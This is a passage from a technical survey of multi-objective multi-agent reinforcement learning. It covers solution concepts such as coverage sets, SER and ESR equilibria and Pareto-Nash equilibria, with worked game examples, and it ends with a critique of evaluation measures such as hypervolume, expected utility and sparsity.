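If the utility is also linear, a convex coverage set is enough. For every vector of weights w, it contains a joint policy π that maximises w · Vπ, where Vπ is the policy's value vector. Suppose a team has four deterministic joint policies with values (10, 0), (0, 10), (4, 4) and (3, 3). The first three make up the Pareto set, since only (3, 3) is dominated. The first two form a convex coverage set, because no weights make (4, 4) the best.

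If the team tosses a coin before each run to choose between the first two policies, its average is (5, 5), which dominates (4, 4). In general, teams that may randomise like this can get a Pareto coverage set by mixing policies from a convex coverage set. All agents have to use the same coin, and they should toss it before the run, since switching back and forth during a run would probably produce erratic behaviour.

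The mixture does not help a user who judges single runs. With u = xy, each of its runs has utility 0, while the policy with (4, 4) has utility 16. Under ESR, a best policy may be missing from the Pareto set, because membership depends only on average returns.

Lin and colleagues use a similar example to argue against ESR. An agent with utility √x + √y chooses among (0.4, 0.4), (0, 1) and (1, 0). ESR selects the first action, which is worth about 1.26, while the others are worth 1 each. Choosing each of the other two half the time gives an average of (0.5, 0.5), which is better on both objectives, but a single run never yields (0.5, 0.5). The example seems to be a reason not to judge single runs by Pareto dominance between averages, rather than a fault in ESR.

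Coverage sets can also help agents that share a reward but not a utility function. These agents agree on which joint policies are dominated, so they can discard those and negotiate over the rest. For linear utilities, Rădulescu and colleagues suggest averaging the agents' weights to find a default compromise.

Dropping dominated options no longer works with individual rewards, because the agents can disagree on which options to drop. If X takes a taxi alone and Y takes the train, a shared taxi dominates this outcome for X but not for Y. Nobody had extended coverage sets to individual rewards when the survey appeared.

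One kind of coverage set includes a notion of fairness. Suppose each objective is one agent's welfare, and all agents agree that more equal outcomes are better if the total stays the same. To compare two vectors, one sorts each from lowest to highest and takes running totals. This gives (1, 6) for (5, 1) and (3, 6) for (3, 3). Because (3, 6) dominates (1, 6), (3, 3) is better than (5, 1), a relation economists call Lorenz dominance. The running totals for (9, 1) are (1, 10), so neither (9, 1) nor (3, 3) Lorenz-dominates the other, and the choice between them is left to the agents.

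Even when agents can make binding agreements, a stable agreement may not exist. In work that the survey describes, Igarashi and Roijers studied agents that form groups, where every member of a group receives the same vector. With one objective, a stable division into groups always exists. They constructed games with two objectives that have no stable division, even though all utilities are linear and the agents' weights are almost identical.

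### Nash equilibrium under each criterion

When agents have individual utilities and cannot make binding agreements, the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing its policy alone. In games with several objectives, what an agent gains depends on the criterion. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2020), in *A utility-based analysis of equilibria in multi-objective normal form games*, define both versions for games with one state. A joint policy π* is an equilibrium if, for every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ,

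- under SER: uᵢ(E[ρᵢ | π*]) ≥ uᵢ(E[ρᵢ | πᵢ, π₋ᵢ*])
- under ESR: E[uᵢ(ρᵢ) | π*] ≥ E[uᵢ(ρᵢ) | πᵢ, π₋ᵢ*]

Under ESR, applying each player's utility function to every vector in the payoff table produces an ordinary finite game with a single score for each player. Nash proved in 1951 that every such game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise, so an ESR equilibrium always exists.

Under SER, there may be none. The proof by Rădulescu and colleagues uses a game in which two players each choose 0, 1 or 2. If player 1 chooses a and player 2 chooses b, both receive (4 − a − b, a + b):

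| | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a = 0** | (4, 0) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
| **a = 1** | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, 3) |
| **a = 2** | (2, 2) | (1, 3) | (0, 4) |

Player 1's utility is x² + y² and player 2's is xy, where x and y are the values of the two objectives. Player 1 therefore wants the objectives to be as unequal as possible, while player 2 wants them to be equal. The players share a team reward, so they conflict only because their utilities differ.

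Let m be the average of player 1's choices, n the average of player 2's, and s = m + n. The expected vector is (4 − s, s), so the utilities under SER are

u₁ = (4 − s)² + s² = 8 + 2(s − 2)²

u₂ = (4 − s)s = 4 − (s − 2)²

This game has no equilibrium. Player 2 can achieve any average between 0 and 2, including 2 − m, which makes s equal to 2 and gives player 2 the highest possible utility. Since player 2 cannot gain by deviating from an equilibrium, s would already have to be 2 there, and player 1's utility would be 8. But player 1 could choose 0 every time, which would put s at a distance of 2 − n from 2, or choose 2 every time, which would put it at a distance of n. These distances add up to 2, so at least one of them is 1 or more, and player 1 could get at least 10 by deviating.

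The formulas also rule out a near-equilibrium. Whatever the players do, player 2 could gain (s − 2)² and player 1 could gain at least 2 − 2(s − 2)², so at least one of them could always gain 2/3 or more.

If the players take turns choosing their best reply, their choices cycle. When player 1 chooses 0, player 2 replies with 2 to restore the balance. Player 1 then switches to 2, player 2 to 0, and player 1 back to 0. No learning method could make them settle, though a researcher who saw learning agents behave like this might suspect a bug or a badly chosen learning rate.

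Under ESR, the same game has an equilibrium in which player 2 always chooses 1 and player 1 chooses 0 or 2 with equal probability. Player 1 gets 3² + 1² = 10 every time, and would get 8 by choosing 1. Player 2 gets 3 every time, and by choosing 0 or 2 would get 0 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 2. Under SER, these strategies give an expected vector of (2, 2), which is worth only 8 to player 1, who would do better by always choosing 0 or always choosing 2.

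### When an SER equilibrium does exist

When a player mixes two equally good replies, the mixture is as good as either reply under ESR but can be worse under SER. For example, if player 2 always chooses 1, then 0 and 2 are each worth 10 to player 1, but an even mixture of them is worth 8. Nash's theorem relies on mixtures of best replies also being best replies.

*On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games With Vectorial Payoffs* (Röpke, Roijers and colleagues, 2021) proves that an SER equilibrium exists if every player's utility function is continuous and quasiconcave. Quasiconcave means that a mixture of two vectors is never worth less than the worse of the two. Linear utilities are quasiconcave, and so is xy if rewards are never negative, but x² + y² is not. A game whose utilities don't meet these conditions may still have an equilibrium.

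Röpke and colleagues also showed that a pure SER equilibrium, one in which nobody randomises, is always an ESR equilibrium. When every player chooses a single action, the outcome is certain, so both criteria give it the same utility. A player who can't gain by switching to another single action under SER therefore can't gain by doing so under ESR. Mixing actions doesn't help either, because under ESR a mixture can't give more utility than the best single action in it.

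A pure equilibrium under ESR may not be one under SER, as the paper's example of a shared gym shows. A resident and an athlete each choose between running and lifting weights, and the objectives are cardiovascular fitness and strength. The resident is better off running whatever the athlete does. The athlete then gets (4, 1) from running and (1, 4) from lifting, and has the utility xy. Under ESR, which values each workout separately, both choices are worth 4, so always running and always lifting are each part of an equilibrium. Under SER, which values the average, the athlete can alternate evenly and get (2.5, 2.5), which is worth 6.25, so neither pure choice is stable. In the paper, the resident uses ESR because they go only now and then, while the athlete uses SER because they train regularly. The criterion therefore has to be chosen for each player separately, and a researcher who applied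 ESR to both would miss that alternating is the athlete's best plan.

If the players' utilities are quasiconvex, meaning that a mixture of two vectors is never worth more than the better of the two, the pure equilibria are the same under both criteria. When players randomise, the criteria may give different numbers of equilibria and may have none in common.

A mediator can sometimes make a game stable when it otherwise has no stable outcome. In a correlated equilibrium, the mediator privately recommends an action to each player, and no player gains by disobeying. In Rădulescu and colleagues' example for the game above, the mediator always recommends action 1 to player 2, and recommends action 0 to player 1 with probability 0.75 and action 2 with probability 0.25. Player 1 expects (3, 1) or (1, 3), depending on the recommendation, and either gives a utility of 10. Player 2 expects (2.5, 1.5),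 which gives a utility of 3.75, and neither player can do better by disobeying.

This works only if player 1 judges each recommendation separately. It might do so if each recommendation lasts a long time, like an electricity price that holds for an hour while a household decides every ten minutes. If recommendations change every round and player 1 averages over them, the expected vector is (2.5, 1.5), which is worth 8.5. Player 1 would then prefer to ignore the mediator and always choose 0.

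### Pareto-Nash equilibrium

All of these equilibria require known utility functions. If agents have individual rewards but their utilities are unknown, the Pareto-Nash equilibrium still applies. A joint policy is a Pareto-Nash equilibrium if no agent can get a value vector that Pareto-dominates its current one by changing only its own policy. An agent would want such an improvement whatever its weights were.

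In *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives*, Lin and colleagues extend this idea from one-state games to Markov games with a fixed number of steps. They prove that every finite game of this kind has a Pareto-Nash equilibrium. Giving every agent any set of positive weights on its objectives turns the game into an ordinary one with single scores, which has a Nash equilibrium. That equilibrium is also Pareto-Nash, because an agent that could deviate to a vector dominating its current one could also raise its weighted sum, which is impossible at a Nash equilibrium.

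They also prove the converse, that every Pareto-Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium for some positive weights. If the other agents' policies are fixed, the remaining agent faces a single-agent decision problem. Its expected vectors depend linearly on how often it takes each action in each state, so the vectors it can reach form a polytope, a region with flat sides and corners. Every point on the Pareto front of a polytope is the best point for some positive weights. The agent's policy is therefore a best reply for those weights, and the same argument applies to the other agents.

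Together, these results let researchers find Pareto-Nash equilibria with methods for single-objective games. The theorem is consistent with the earlier finding that no weights select (4, 4) over (10, 0) and (0, 10). An agent that may randomise can reach (5, 5), so (4, 4) is not on its Pareto front.

Lin and colleagues prefer Pareto-Nash equilibria to equilibria based on utility functions, partly because SER equilibria may not exist. But a Pareto-Nash equilibrium can exist without being stable. In the game without an SER equilibrium, the two components of every vector add up to 4, so no vector dominates another and every joint policy is a Pareto-Nash equilibrium, yet players 1 and 2 would never settle on any of them. Pareto-Nash equilibria are guaranteed to be stable only for agents with suitable linear utilities, and Lin and colleagues leave non-linear preferences to future work.

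The theory also covers agents that have to learn the game before anybody chooses the weights. In a first phase, the agents explore wherever their model of the game is still uncertain, without any preferences. Afterwards, for any weights a user asks about, a program computes an equilibrium of the learned model. With high probability, no agent can then improve all its objectives by more than ε through a change of its own policy. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of runs needed grows as

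H⁴S²A / ε²

where H is the number of steps in a run, S the number of states and A the number of joint actions. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many runs. Because A grows exponentially with the number of agents, so does the number of runs. The method also needs one central learner that picks everyone's actions during exploration, and an exact solver for Nash equilibria. If there are several equilibria for the same weights, it may return only one. For two commuters with a weight of 0.7 on cost, it might find that both take the train and never mention that they could share a taxi.

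The guarantee is for a weaker concept, weak Pareto-Nash equilibrium, which rules out only deviations that improve every objective at once. Suppose an agent chooses an action worth (0, 0) when another is worth (1, 0). Switching would improve only the first objective, so the choice is a weak Pareto-Nash equilibrium but not a Pareto-Nash equilibrium. Lin and colleagues use the weak version because its violations are easier to measure.

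### A definition that gives a different answer

In the MOMAland paper, Felten and colleagues describe Pareto-Nash equilibrium much as Lin and colleagues do, with each agent's vector on the Pareto front that results from keeping the other agents' policies fixed. Their formal definition is different. Under it, a joint policy π dominates π′ if every agent's vector under π is at least as good on all objectives as under π′, and at least one agent's vector is better on some objective. The Pareto-Nash set contains every joint policy that no other joint policy dominates. This definition compares all joint policies, including those that differ in several agents' behaviour, so it tests whether the agents could improve together rather than whether one of them would deviate.

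The prisoner's dilemma shows the difference with just one objective. (A second objective that is always zero would make it multi-objective without changing anything.) Röpke and colleagues use these payoffs:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium under the definition with unilateral deviations. This agrees with Nash equilibrium, as it should when there is only one objective. MOMAland's formal definition excludes mutual defection, because both players prefer mutual cooperation, and includes the other three outcomes, although in each of them at least one player would rather defect.

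Felten and colleagues note that their definition agrees with ordinary Pareto dominance when agents have a team reward. Their formula does agree, but the idea in their text does not, because a team can be stuck at a poor outcome that no member can improve alone. The formula reasonably defines joint efficiency, and a researcher might well want to compute the set it gives, but calling the members of that set equilibria would be misleading.

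### Does the concept rule out enough?

*Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* argues that Pareto-Nash equilibrium, when defined by unilateral deviations, can admit nearly every policy. In its example, two agents share a reward with two objectives. Each agent sets a number between −1 and 1, and its action is this number plus random noise. Raising either number improves the first objective and worsens the second. Neither agent, acting alone, can therefore improve one objective without worsening the other, so every pair of numbers is a Pareto-Nash equilibrium.

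Many of these pairs are poor choices for a team. If the agents move together from (0, 0) to (0.25, −0.25), the first objective rises by about 1.6% and the second by about 5.3%. This is possible because agent 1 has more influence on the first objective and agent 2 on the second. The paper proposes giving the team a separate overall goal, such as winning, and looking for preferences whose equilibrium best serves that goal.

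In the commuting game, too, all four outcomes are Pareto-Nash equilibria, along with every way of randomising between them, because neither the taxi nor the train ever dominates the other for either commuter.

One could reply that this is the right answer when nothing is known about the commuters' weights. Each of the four outcomes is an equilibrium for some pair of weights, so a method that excluded one would be wrong about some commuters. On this view, the set is large because the researcher knows little about the weights, and it shrinks once they learn more. In the prisoner's dilemma, where the weights make no difference, the set contains only one outcome.

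The reply also weakens the example with the two numbers. In that example, (0, 0) is an equilibrium only if agent 2's ratio of the weight on the first objective to the weight on the second is three times agent 1's. If both agents work for one user and have the same weights, at least one of them can gain by moving away from (0, 0). Much of the problem comes from letting members of a team have unrelated preferences.

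But the objection is right that the Pareto set is a better target for a team than Pareto-Nash equilibrium. Even when the weights are known and equal, a team can be in an equilibrium that is worse for everyone than another, and with a team reward there is no reason to accept this. Pareto-Nash equilibrium suits agents with individual rewards, as a test of whether an outcome could last, but the researcher still needs another standard to choose among the outcomes that pass.

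### Public goods with non-linear utilities

Orzan and colleagues studied how the shape of the utility function affects cooperation in their game of investing coins or keeping them. They give each player the utility function

u = (share of the pot)^β + coins kept

With β = 1, this is the ordinary sum. The return on an investment depends on what others do, so Orzan and colleagues call players with β below 1 risk-averse and those with β above 1 risk-seeking.

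Suppose two players have four coins each and the pot grows by a factor of f = 1.5. If the other player invests, investing is worth 6^β and keeping is worth 3^β + 4. If the other player keeps, investing is worth 3^β and keeping is worth 4. For β from 1 to about 1.12, the only pure equilibrium is for both to keep their coins. Between about 1.12 and 1.26, both investing is also an equilibrium. Above 1.26, investing is better whatever the other player does. These results hold under both SER and ESR because the utility function is convex for β ≥ 1, so the theorem of Röpke and colleagues on quasiconvex utilities applies.

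Orzan and colleagues measure how much the group loses through selfishness using the price of anarchy, the highest possible sum of utilities divided by the sum in the worst equilibrium. At β = 1 it is 12/8 = 1.5. At β = 1.2 it rises to about 2.1, because investing together has become more valuable but both players may still keep their coins. Above β = 1.26 it drops to 1.

For β below 1, the criteria differ slightly. With β = 0.5, both players keep everything under ESR. Under SER, their probabilities of investing add up to 3/64, about 5%, because a player with this utility greatly values the first small amount of the public good.

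With these numbers and f at only 0.5, the equilibrium in which both players keep their coins survives for every β, although Orzan and colleagues expect it to disappear when β is large enough. A lone investor's share of the pot is 4 × 0.5 / 2 = 1, and 1^β is 1 for every β, so keeping four coins is always better. Large values of β only make it easier to sustain cooperation that already exists.

In the experiments, 20 agents learned under SER. In each training round, four of them played ten times with a value of f drawn at random between 0.5 and 6.5. With four players, a player with β = 1 does better by keeping when f is below 4 and by investing when f is above 4.

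Agents with β = 1 learned roughly this. Those with β = 0.5 mostly kept their coins in every game, even at f = 6.5. Those with β of 2 or more invested far more often in all games, but with β = 2 and f = 0.5 they did not settle on either action, which fits the game having two equilibria. When agents saw f only with a random error, those with β = 1 invested more in the games where keeping their coins is the better choice, probably because they could no longer reliably tell these games from the others.

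These results are probably not about risk. Under SER, the utility function applies to the average share of the pot, so a certain 6 coins and an even chance of 0 or 12 are worth the same for every β. A player's attitude to risk would show up under ESR. Under SER, β changes how much the public good counts compared with private coins. With β = 2, a share of 6 counts as 36, so agents unsurprisingly invest.

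The results also depend on the unit used to count coins. At f = 1.5 and β = 2, a player with four coins should invest even if the other keeps, because investing yields 3² = 9 and keeping yields 4. If each player's four coins were counted as one large coin, investing alone would yield 0.75² ≈ 0.56 and keeping would yield 1, so keeping would be the better reply. The unit is therefore part of the definition of such a utility function.

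In the last set of experiments, each agent had its own β, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 1. With a standard deviation of 0.5 and no error in f, the agents did not settle on investing even at f = 6.5, although they do when every agent has β = 1. With standard deviations of 2 and 3, they invested more in all games. One likely reason is that raising β can add far more utility than lowering it by the same amount removes. For a share of 6, raising β from 1 to 3 adds 210 to a player's utility, while lowering it from 1 to −1 subtracts less than 6.

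## Measuring how good a set of trade-offs is

Once researchers have decided what counts as a solution to a game, they need to measure how close an algorithm has come to one. If a team's preferences are unknown, the algorithm returns a set of joint policies, and researchers have to compare the set's value vectors with those another algorithm found.

Suppose one algorithm finds a single joint policy with value vector (3, 3), and another finds two, with value vectors (1, 4) and (4, 1). No vector in either set dominates a vector in the other. A user who weights the objectives equally gets 3 from the single policy and 2.5 from the pair. A user who puts a weight of 0.9 on the first objective gets 3 from the single policy and 3.7 from the pair. The better set depends on the user. An algorithm that found all three policies would be at least as good as either for every user, but results are seldom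 so clear. Felten and colleagues point out in the MOMAland paper that one front may be better in one region and worse in another, and that fronts with many objectives are hard to draw.

Researchers therefore reduce each set to a few numbers, and each number favours some kinds of sets over others. *A Toolkit for Reliable Benchmarking and Research in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Felten, Alegre and colleagues, 2023), a paper on software for single agents, notes that researchers have not agreed on which numbers to prefer.

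### Four common measures

Let F be the set of value vectors that an algorithm found, without the dominated ones. The four measures are:

- cardinality: C(F) = |F|, the number of vectors in F
- hypervolume: HV(F, z) = the volume of all points p with z ≤ p ≤ v for at least one v in F
- expected utility: EU(F) = E[ max w · v ], where the maximum is over the vectors v in F and the average over weights w
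- sparsity: S(F) = 1/(|F| − 1) × Σⱼ Σᵢ (Lⱼ(i) − Lⱼ(i + 1))²

In the hypervolume formula, z is a reference point that should be worse than every vector in F, and the inequalities hold on each objective. Expected utility assumes linear utilities, usually with all weights equally likely. In the sparsity formula, Lⱼ is the sorted list of the set's values on objective j. Lower is better for sparsity, and higher is better for the other three measures.

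With two objectives, the hypervolume is an area that can be divided into vertical strips. For the points (1, 4), (3, 3) and (4, 1) with the reference point (0, 0), the area is 4 high between 0 and 1 on the first objective, 3 high between 1 and 3, and 1 high between 3 and 4. The hypervolume is therefore 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 11.

To compute the expected utility, let w be the weight on the first objective. The vectors (1, 4), (3, 3) and (4, 1) are then worth 4 − 3w, 3 and 1 + 3w, respectively. Users with w below 1/3 choose (1, 4), users with w above 2/3 choose (4, 1), and both groups get 3.5 on average. Everyone else chooses (3, 3) and gets 3. Each of the three groups contains a third of the users, so the expected utility is 10/3.

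The table compares four sets:

| Set | Cardinality | Hypervolume from (0, 0) | Hypervolume from (−10, −10) | Expected utility | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 1 | 9 | 169 | 3 | undefined |
| (1, 4), (4, 1) | 2 | 7 | 187 | 3.25 | 18 |
| (1, 4), (2, 2), (4, 1) | 3 | 8 | 188 | 3.25 | 5 |
| (1, 4), (3, 3), (4, 1) | 3 | 11 | 191 | 3.33 | 5 |

### Hypervolume

Hypervolume is higher for sets that are close to the true front and cover much of it. Its main advantage is that if set A contains a match or an improvement for every vector in set B, and B does not do the same for A, then A is guaranteed to have the larger hypervolume. *The Hypervolume Indicator* (Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete, 2020) states that only measures based on hypervolume have this property.

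The guarantee holds only for vectors that are better than the reference point on every objective. Suppose an algorithm adds (10, 0) to the three vectors above. Its second value equals that of the reference point (0, 0), so it adds no area and the hypervolume stays at 11. Expected utility rises from 3.33 to about 5.6, because users who care mostly about the first objective now get much more utility.

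Hypervolume can also rise without benefiting a user whose utility is linear. Adding (2, 2) to (1, 4) and (4, 1) raises it from 7 to 8, but (2, 2) is worth 2 for every w, and the better of the other two is always worth at least 2.5. No linear weighting selects (2, 2), so expected utility stays at 3.25. A set with (1, 4) and (4.2, 1) has a hypervolume of 7.2 and therefore ranks below the set with (2, 2), although it would leave no user with linear utility worse off and many better off. Hayes and colleagues therefore consider hypervolume inapplicable when the utility is known to be linear. If the utility may be non-linear, the extra policy can be useful. A user whose utility is the lower of the two objectives, as in the original rules of Ingenious, gets 2 from (2, 2) and only 1 from each of the others.

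Differences in hypervolume are also hard to interpret. In the commuting game, the unit would be euros times minutes, and it is unclear what a gain of 50 euro-minutes is worth to a commuter. Computing hypervolume exactly also becomes slow with many objectives, which matters for a game like MO-Connect4 that can have up to 20.

### How the reference point changes the winner

With the reference point at (0, 0), the single point (3, 3) has a hypervolume of 9, while the pair (1, 4) and (4, 1) has a hypervolume of 7. Moving the reference point to (−10, −10) reverses the order, with 169 for the single point and 187 for the pair. With the reference point at (−1, −1), both have a hypervolume of 16.

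Moving the reference point back by r on both objectives adds r² to the area, plus r times the sum of the set's best values on each objective. This sum is 8 for the pair and 6 for (3, 3), so moving the point back adds more area for the pair. *Differentiable Expected Hypervolume Improvement for Parallel Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2020) describes the general effect, in which a distant reference point favours extreme vectors and a close one gives more weight to the vectors between them.

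Published rules for choosing the reference point differ enough to change which algorithm wins. The toolkit paper suggests dividing the lowest possible reward per step by 1 − γ, which gives the worst possible return. If the lowest reward were −0.1 on both objectives and γ were 0.99, the reference point would be (−10, −10), and the pair would win. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) starts from the nadir, which combines the worst value on each objective among the non-dominated vectors, and goes a tenth of their range beyond it. For the vectors from both algorithms, the nadir is (1, 1) and the range is 3, so the reference point is (0.7, 0.7) and (3, 3) wins by 5.29 to 1.89.

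Both rules are reasonable, so a ranking that holds under only one of them is weak evidence. If users have a minimum they would accept on each objective, those minimums are a natural reference point, because anything below them adds nothing to the score. Under the nadir rule, adding another algorithm to the comparison can move the reference point and change how the others rank, so one has to recompute every score.

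The reference point also affects how large an improvement looks, which was the difficulty with the tiny gain in MOSMAC. Adding (3, 3) to the pair increases the area by 4 with either reference point in the table. This is a gain of 57% from (0, 0) but only 2% from (−10, −10).

### Expected utility

Expected utility is easier to interpret because it is the utility an average user gets by choosing the best policy in the set. It requires no reference point, but it requires a distribution of users. If all weights between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the pair has an expected utility of 3.25, compared with 3 for (3, 3). If the range narrows to 0.4 to 0.6, the pair's expected utility falls to 2.65, below that of (3, 3).

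The ranking by expected utility also depends on the units of the objectives. With uniform weights, (3, 3) has an expected utility of 3 and (4, 1) has 2.5. If a researcher counts the first objective in units a tenth as large, the vectors become (30, 3) and (40, 1), and the second now has the higher expected utility, 20.5 against 16.5. The ranking by hypervolume stays the same, because with (0, 0) as the reference point, the hypervolumes go from 9 and 4 to 90 and 40.

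In practice, researchers average over a grid of weights, and the grid becomes coarser as objectives are added. *C-MORL* (2024) uses steps of 0.01 for two objectives, 0.1 for three or four, and 0.5 for six or nine. Six objectives with steps of 0.5 give only 21 weight vectors. Each puts all the weight on one objective or splits it equally between two, so the average leaves out users who care about three or more.

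An average can also hide a group of users who do badly. Maximum utility loss is the most that any user loses by having to choose from F instead of a reference set. Compared with the set of all three policies, the maximum loss is 0.5 for the pair, at equal weights, and 1 for (3, 3), at either extreme. When utility may not be linear, Hayes and colleagues prefer the ε-metric to hypervolume. It is the smallest amount that, added to every component of the vectors in F, makes them match or dominate the whole reference set. Here it is 1 for (3, 3) and 2 for the pair, so the two measures rank them in opposite order. Both measures need a good reference set. The true front is rarely available, so researchers usually build the reference set by combining everything that the tested algorithms found.

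### Cardinality and sparsity

Cardinality shows how many trade-offs a user can choose from, but better results can lower it. If an algorithm that has found (1, 4), (3, 3) and (4, 1) then finds (4, 4), the new vector dominates the others and cardinality falls from 3 to 1. Cardinality also counts two almost identical policies as two trade-offs.

Sparsity measures the gaps between neighbouring solutions. For (1, 4), (3, 3) and (4, 1), the sorted values on each objective are 1, 3 and 4, with gaps of 2 and 1. The squared gaps add up to 5 per objective and 10 in total, and dividing by |F| − 1 = 2 gives a sparsity of 5. Replacing (3, 3) with (2, 2) changes the sorted values to 1, 2 and 4 but leaves sparsity at 5, although (3, 3) is better on both objectives.

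Sparsity doesn't measure how good the solutions are, and an algorithm can score well on it by finding only a small part of the front. Dividing every value by 10 would make all the policies worse but reduce sparsity from 5 to 0.05. Adding (10, 0) to the original three would give users a valuable new option but increase sparsity to about 15.7. *LEMUR* (2026) warns that a front with a single solution can appear to have excellent sparsity, and Xia and Herrmann print a dash in such cases. In their experiments, one algorithm had the best sparsity on three of four tasks, but its hypervolume on those tasks was 24% to 37% below the best.

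Papers also use the name "sparsity" for different formulas. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) averages the distances between neighbouring vectors without squaring them, which gives 2.24 instead of 5 in the example. The two formulas can rank sets differently. Distances of 1 and 5 have a lower average than distances of 3.5 and 3.5, but a higher average square. Given these problems, sparsity is useful mainly for comparing sets that have similar hypervolumes and cover a similar range.

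### Whether the agents follow the weights

Some algorithms train one policy that takes the user's weights as an input. The formula for expected utility above assumes that the user always gets the best policy in the set, but an agent trained this way might respond badly to the weights. Suppose it plays (1, 4) when the user cares more about the first objective and (4, 1) when the user cares more about the second. Its expected utility by the formula is still 3.25, but its users get only 1.75 on average.

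The remedy is to score each weight vector with the policy the agent actually uses for it. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines expected utility this way. Both versions are called expected utility, so a paper should state which one it uses.

de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, tested whether the usual measures can detect an agent that ignores the weights. They compared an agent that receives the weights with two that don't, on versions of Tetris, Snake and a battle-arena game with three objectives each. In the battle-arena game, one of the agents without weights had a hypervolume of 1.33, compared with 0.37 for the agent that received them, and it also had a higher expected utility. The agent with weights had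 the higher hypervolume only in Tetris.

One proposed measure is the rank correlation, for each objective, between its weight and the agent's return on it. A value of 1 means that a higher weight always brings a higher return. For the agent with weights, the correlations in Tetris were between 0.70 and 0.87, but one objective in Snake had a correlation of −0.66, so a higher weight on it tended to bring a lower return.

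This check is useful, but it does not show that the high scores were wrong. The agent that ignored the weights often played better, and most users would prefer a strong agent they cannot adjust to a weak, adjustable one. With three or more objectives, even a perfect agent may have a correlation below 1. Suppose the best policies have returns of (5, 5, 0) and (4, 0, 10). An agent with weights of (0.3, 0.7, 0) should choose the first, and one with weights of (0.4, 0, 0.6) should choose the second. The weight on the first objective rises from 0.3 to 0.4 while its return falls from 5 to 4, although both choices are optimal.

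### Which measures fit which game

If the agents have a team reward and the user's utility is unknown, each joint policy has one value vector, and all the measures above apply. Expected utility is the natural choice if the utility is linear. Hypervolume and the ε-metric make weaker assumptions and are better if the utility could have any shape. All these measures use average returns, so they suit users who judge by the average (SER). For users who judge single runs by a non-linear utility (ESR), one must apply the utility to each run before averaging.

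If the utilities are known, every agent's result is a single number, and researchers can use the standard measures for games with several agents. They can plot each agent's utility during training, add up the utilities to measure social welfare, and calculate how far the agents are from equilibrium. A simple measure of this distance is the most any agent could gain by changing only its own policy.

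These measures complement each other, as the two commuters with a weight of 0.7 on cost show:

| Outcome | Sum of utilities | Largest gain from switching alone |
|---|---|---|
| both take the taxi | −20 | 0 |
| both take the train | −25 | 0 |
| one takes each | −29.5 | 4.5 |

Distance from equilibrium doesn't distinguish a shared taxi from two train tickets, and social welfare alone would not show that the mixed outcome is unstable. The two measures can also rank outcomes in opposite orders. One road network in MO-RouteChoice has a shortcut that every driver takes at equilibrium, for an average travel time of 18. If all the drivers ignored it and split evenly between the other two routes, the average would be 15, but each driver would then have an incentive to take the shortcut.

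In larger games, finding an agent's best alternative policy is itself a learning problem. Researchers can freeze the other agents and train a challenger against them, as Littman did in his football game. The challenger may not find the best reply, so a small gain doesn't prove that the agents are near an equilibrium.

Learning curves can mislead when they show only averages. In the game without an SER equilibrium, the players' best replies form a cycle in which player 1's utility alternates between 8 and 16. If different runs are at different points of the cycle, their average is a flat line at about 12, and the agents seem to have settled. Plotting a few individual runs would reveal the cycle.

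There is no established measure for individual rewards with unknown utilities. In this setting, the value of a joint policy is a table with a row for each agent, and the vectors one agent can reach depend on what the others do. In the commuting game, with a reference point of (−30, −40), X's options have a hypervolume of 650 if Y takes the taxi and 450 if Y takes the train, even though X is no worse at making decisions. X has a different front for each choice Y might make, and the game doesn't determine which one to measure.

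Researchers could join all the rows into one long vector and measure its front, but this would ignore whether any agent would deviate, as does MOMAland's formal definition of the Pareto-Nash set. They could also add up the agents' vectors, which shows how good the trade-offs are only for someone who owns all the agents. They would learn more by drawing weights for every agent many times, treating each draw as a game with known utilities, and reporting welfare and distance from equilibrium across the draws. However, the number of combinations grows quickly, and ten agents with five possible weight vectors each already have almost 10 million.

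### Reporting the results

After training, the policies should be frozen and evaluated in new runs with the original rewards. Many algorithms normalise rewards during training, and the scaling can differ from run to run, so the same behaviour could receive different scores. Hayes and colleagues also advise against using the algorithm's own estimates of its policies' values, because these can be noisy or systematically wrong.

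An evaluation should average each joint policy's returns over runs before removing dominated vectors. Suppose a joint policy yields (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal chance, so its value is (2, 2). Treating the two outcomes as separate solutions would produce a front with an expected utility of 3, although the policy is worth 2 to every user with a linear utility function.

Published results should include the reference point and how it was chosen, the weights used for expected utility, the discount factor and any normalisation of the scores. With several agents, they should also include how the agents' rewards were combined. MOMAland's wrapper for merging all agents into one can return the sum or the average of their reward vectors. With two agents and three objectives, each component of the sum is twice that of the average, so the hypervolume measured from (0, 0, 0) is eight times as large.

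Evaluations should repeat the whole training process with several random seeds and report confidence intervals. The toolkit paper uses ten runs per algorithm with 95% intervals, and the MOMAland paper does the same for its walkers. Xia and Herrmann use three seeds and report standard deviations, which make the results look more precise than they are, because with three seeds a 95% interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations to each side of the mean, compared with about 0.7 with ten seeds. On one of their tasks, the two best methods differ by 13 in hypervolume, with standard deviations of 20 and 30, so three seeds are too few to tell which is better.

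Plotted fronts need the same care. The front shown for the walkers comes from the run with the largest hypervolume, and the toolkit paper shows the front with the highest expected utility across all runs. Such plots show what an algorithm can do in its best run, so a front from a typical run, or from every run in a faint colour, would give a fairer impression.

A comparison of algorithms should use at least two measures, including one for the quality of the solutions and one for their variety. In the toolkit's test with a simulated running robot, two algorithms did best on hypervolume and expected utility, while two others did best on sparsity. The comparison should also give the training budget in both steps and hours, because one algorithm in this test had 5 million steps and the others had 200,000 or fewer.

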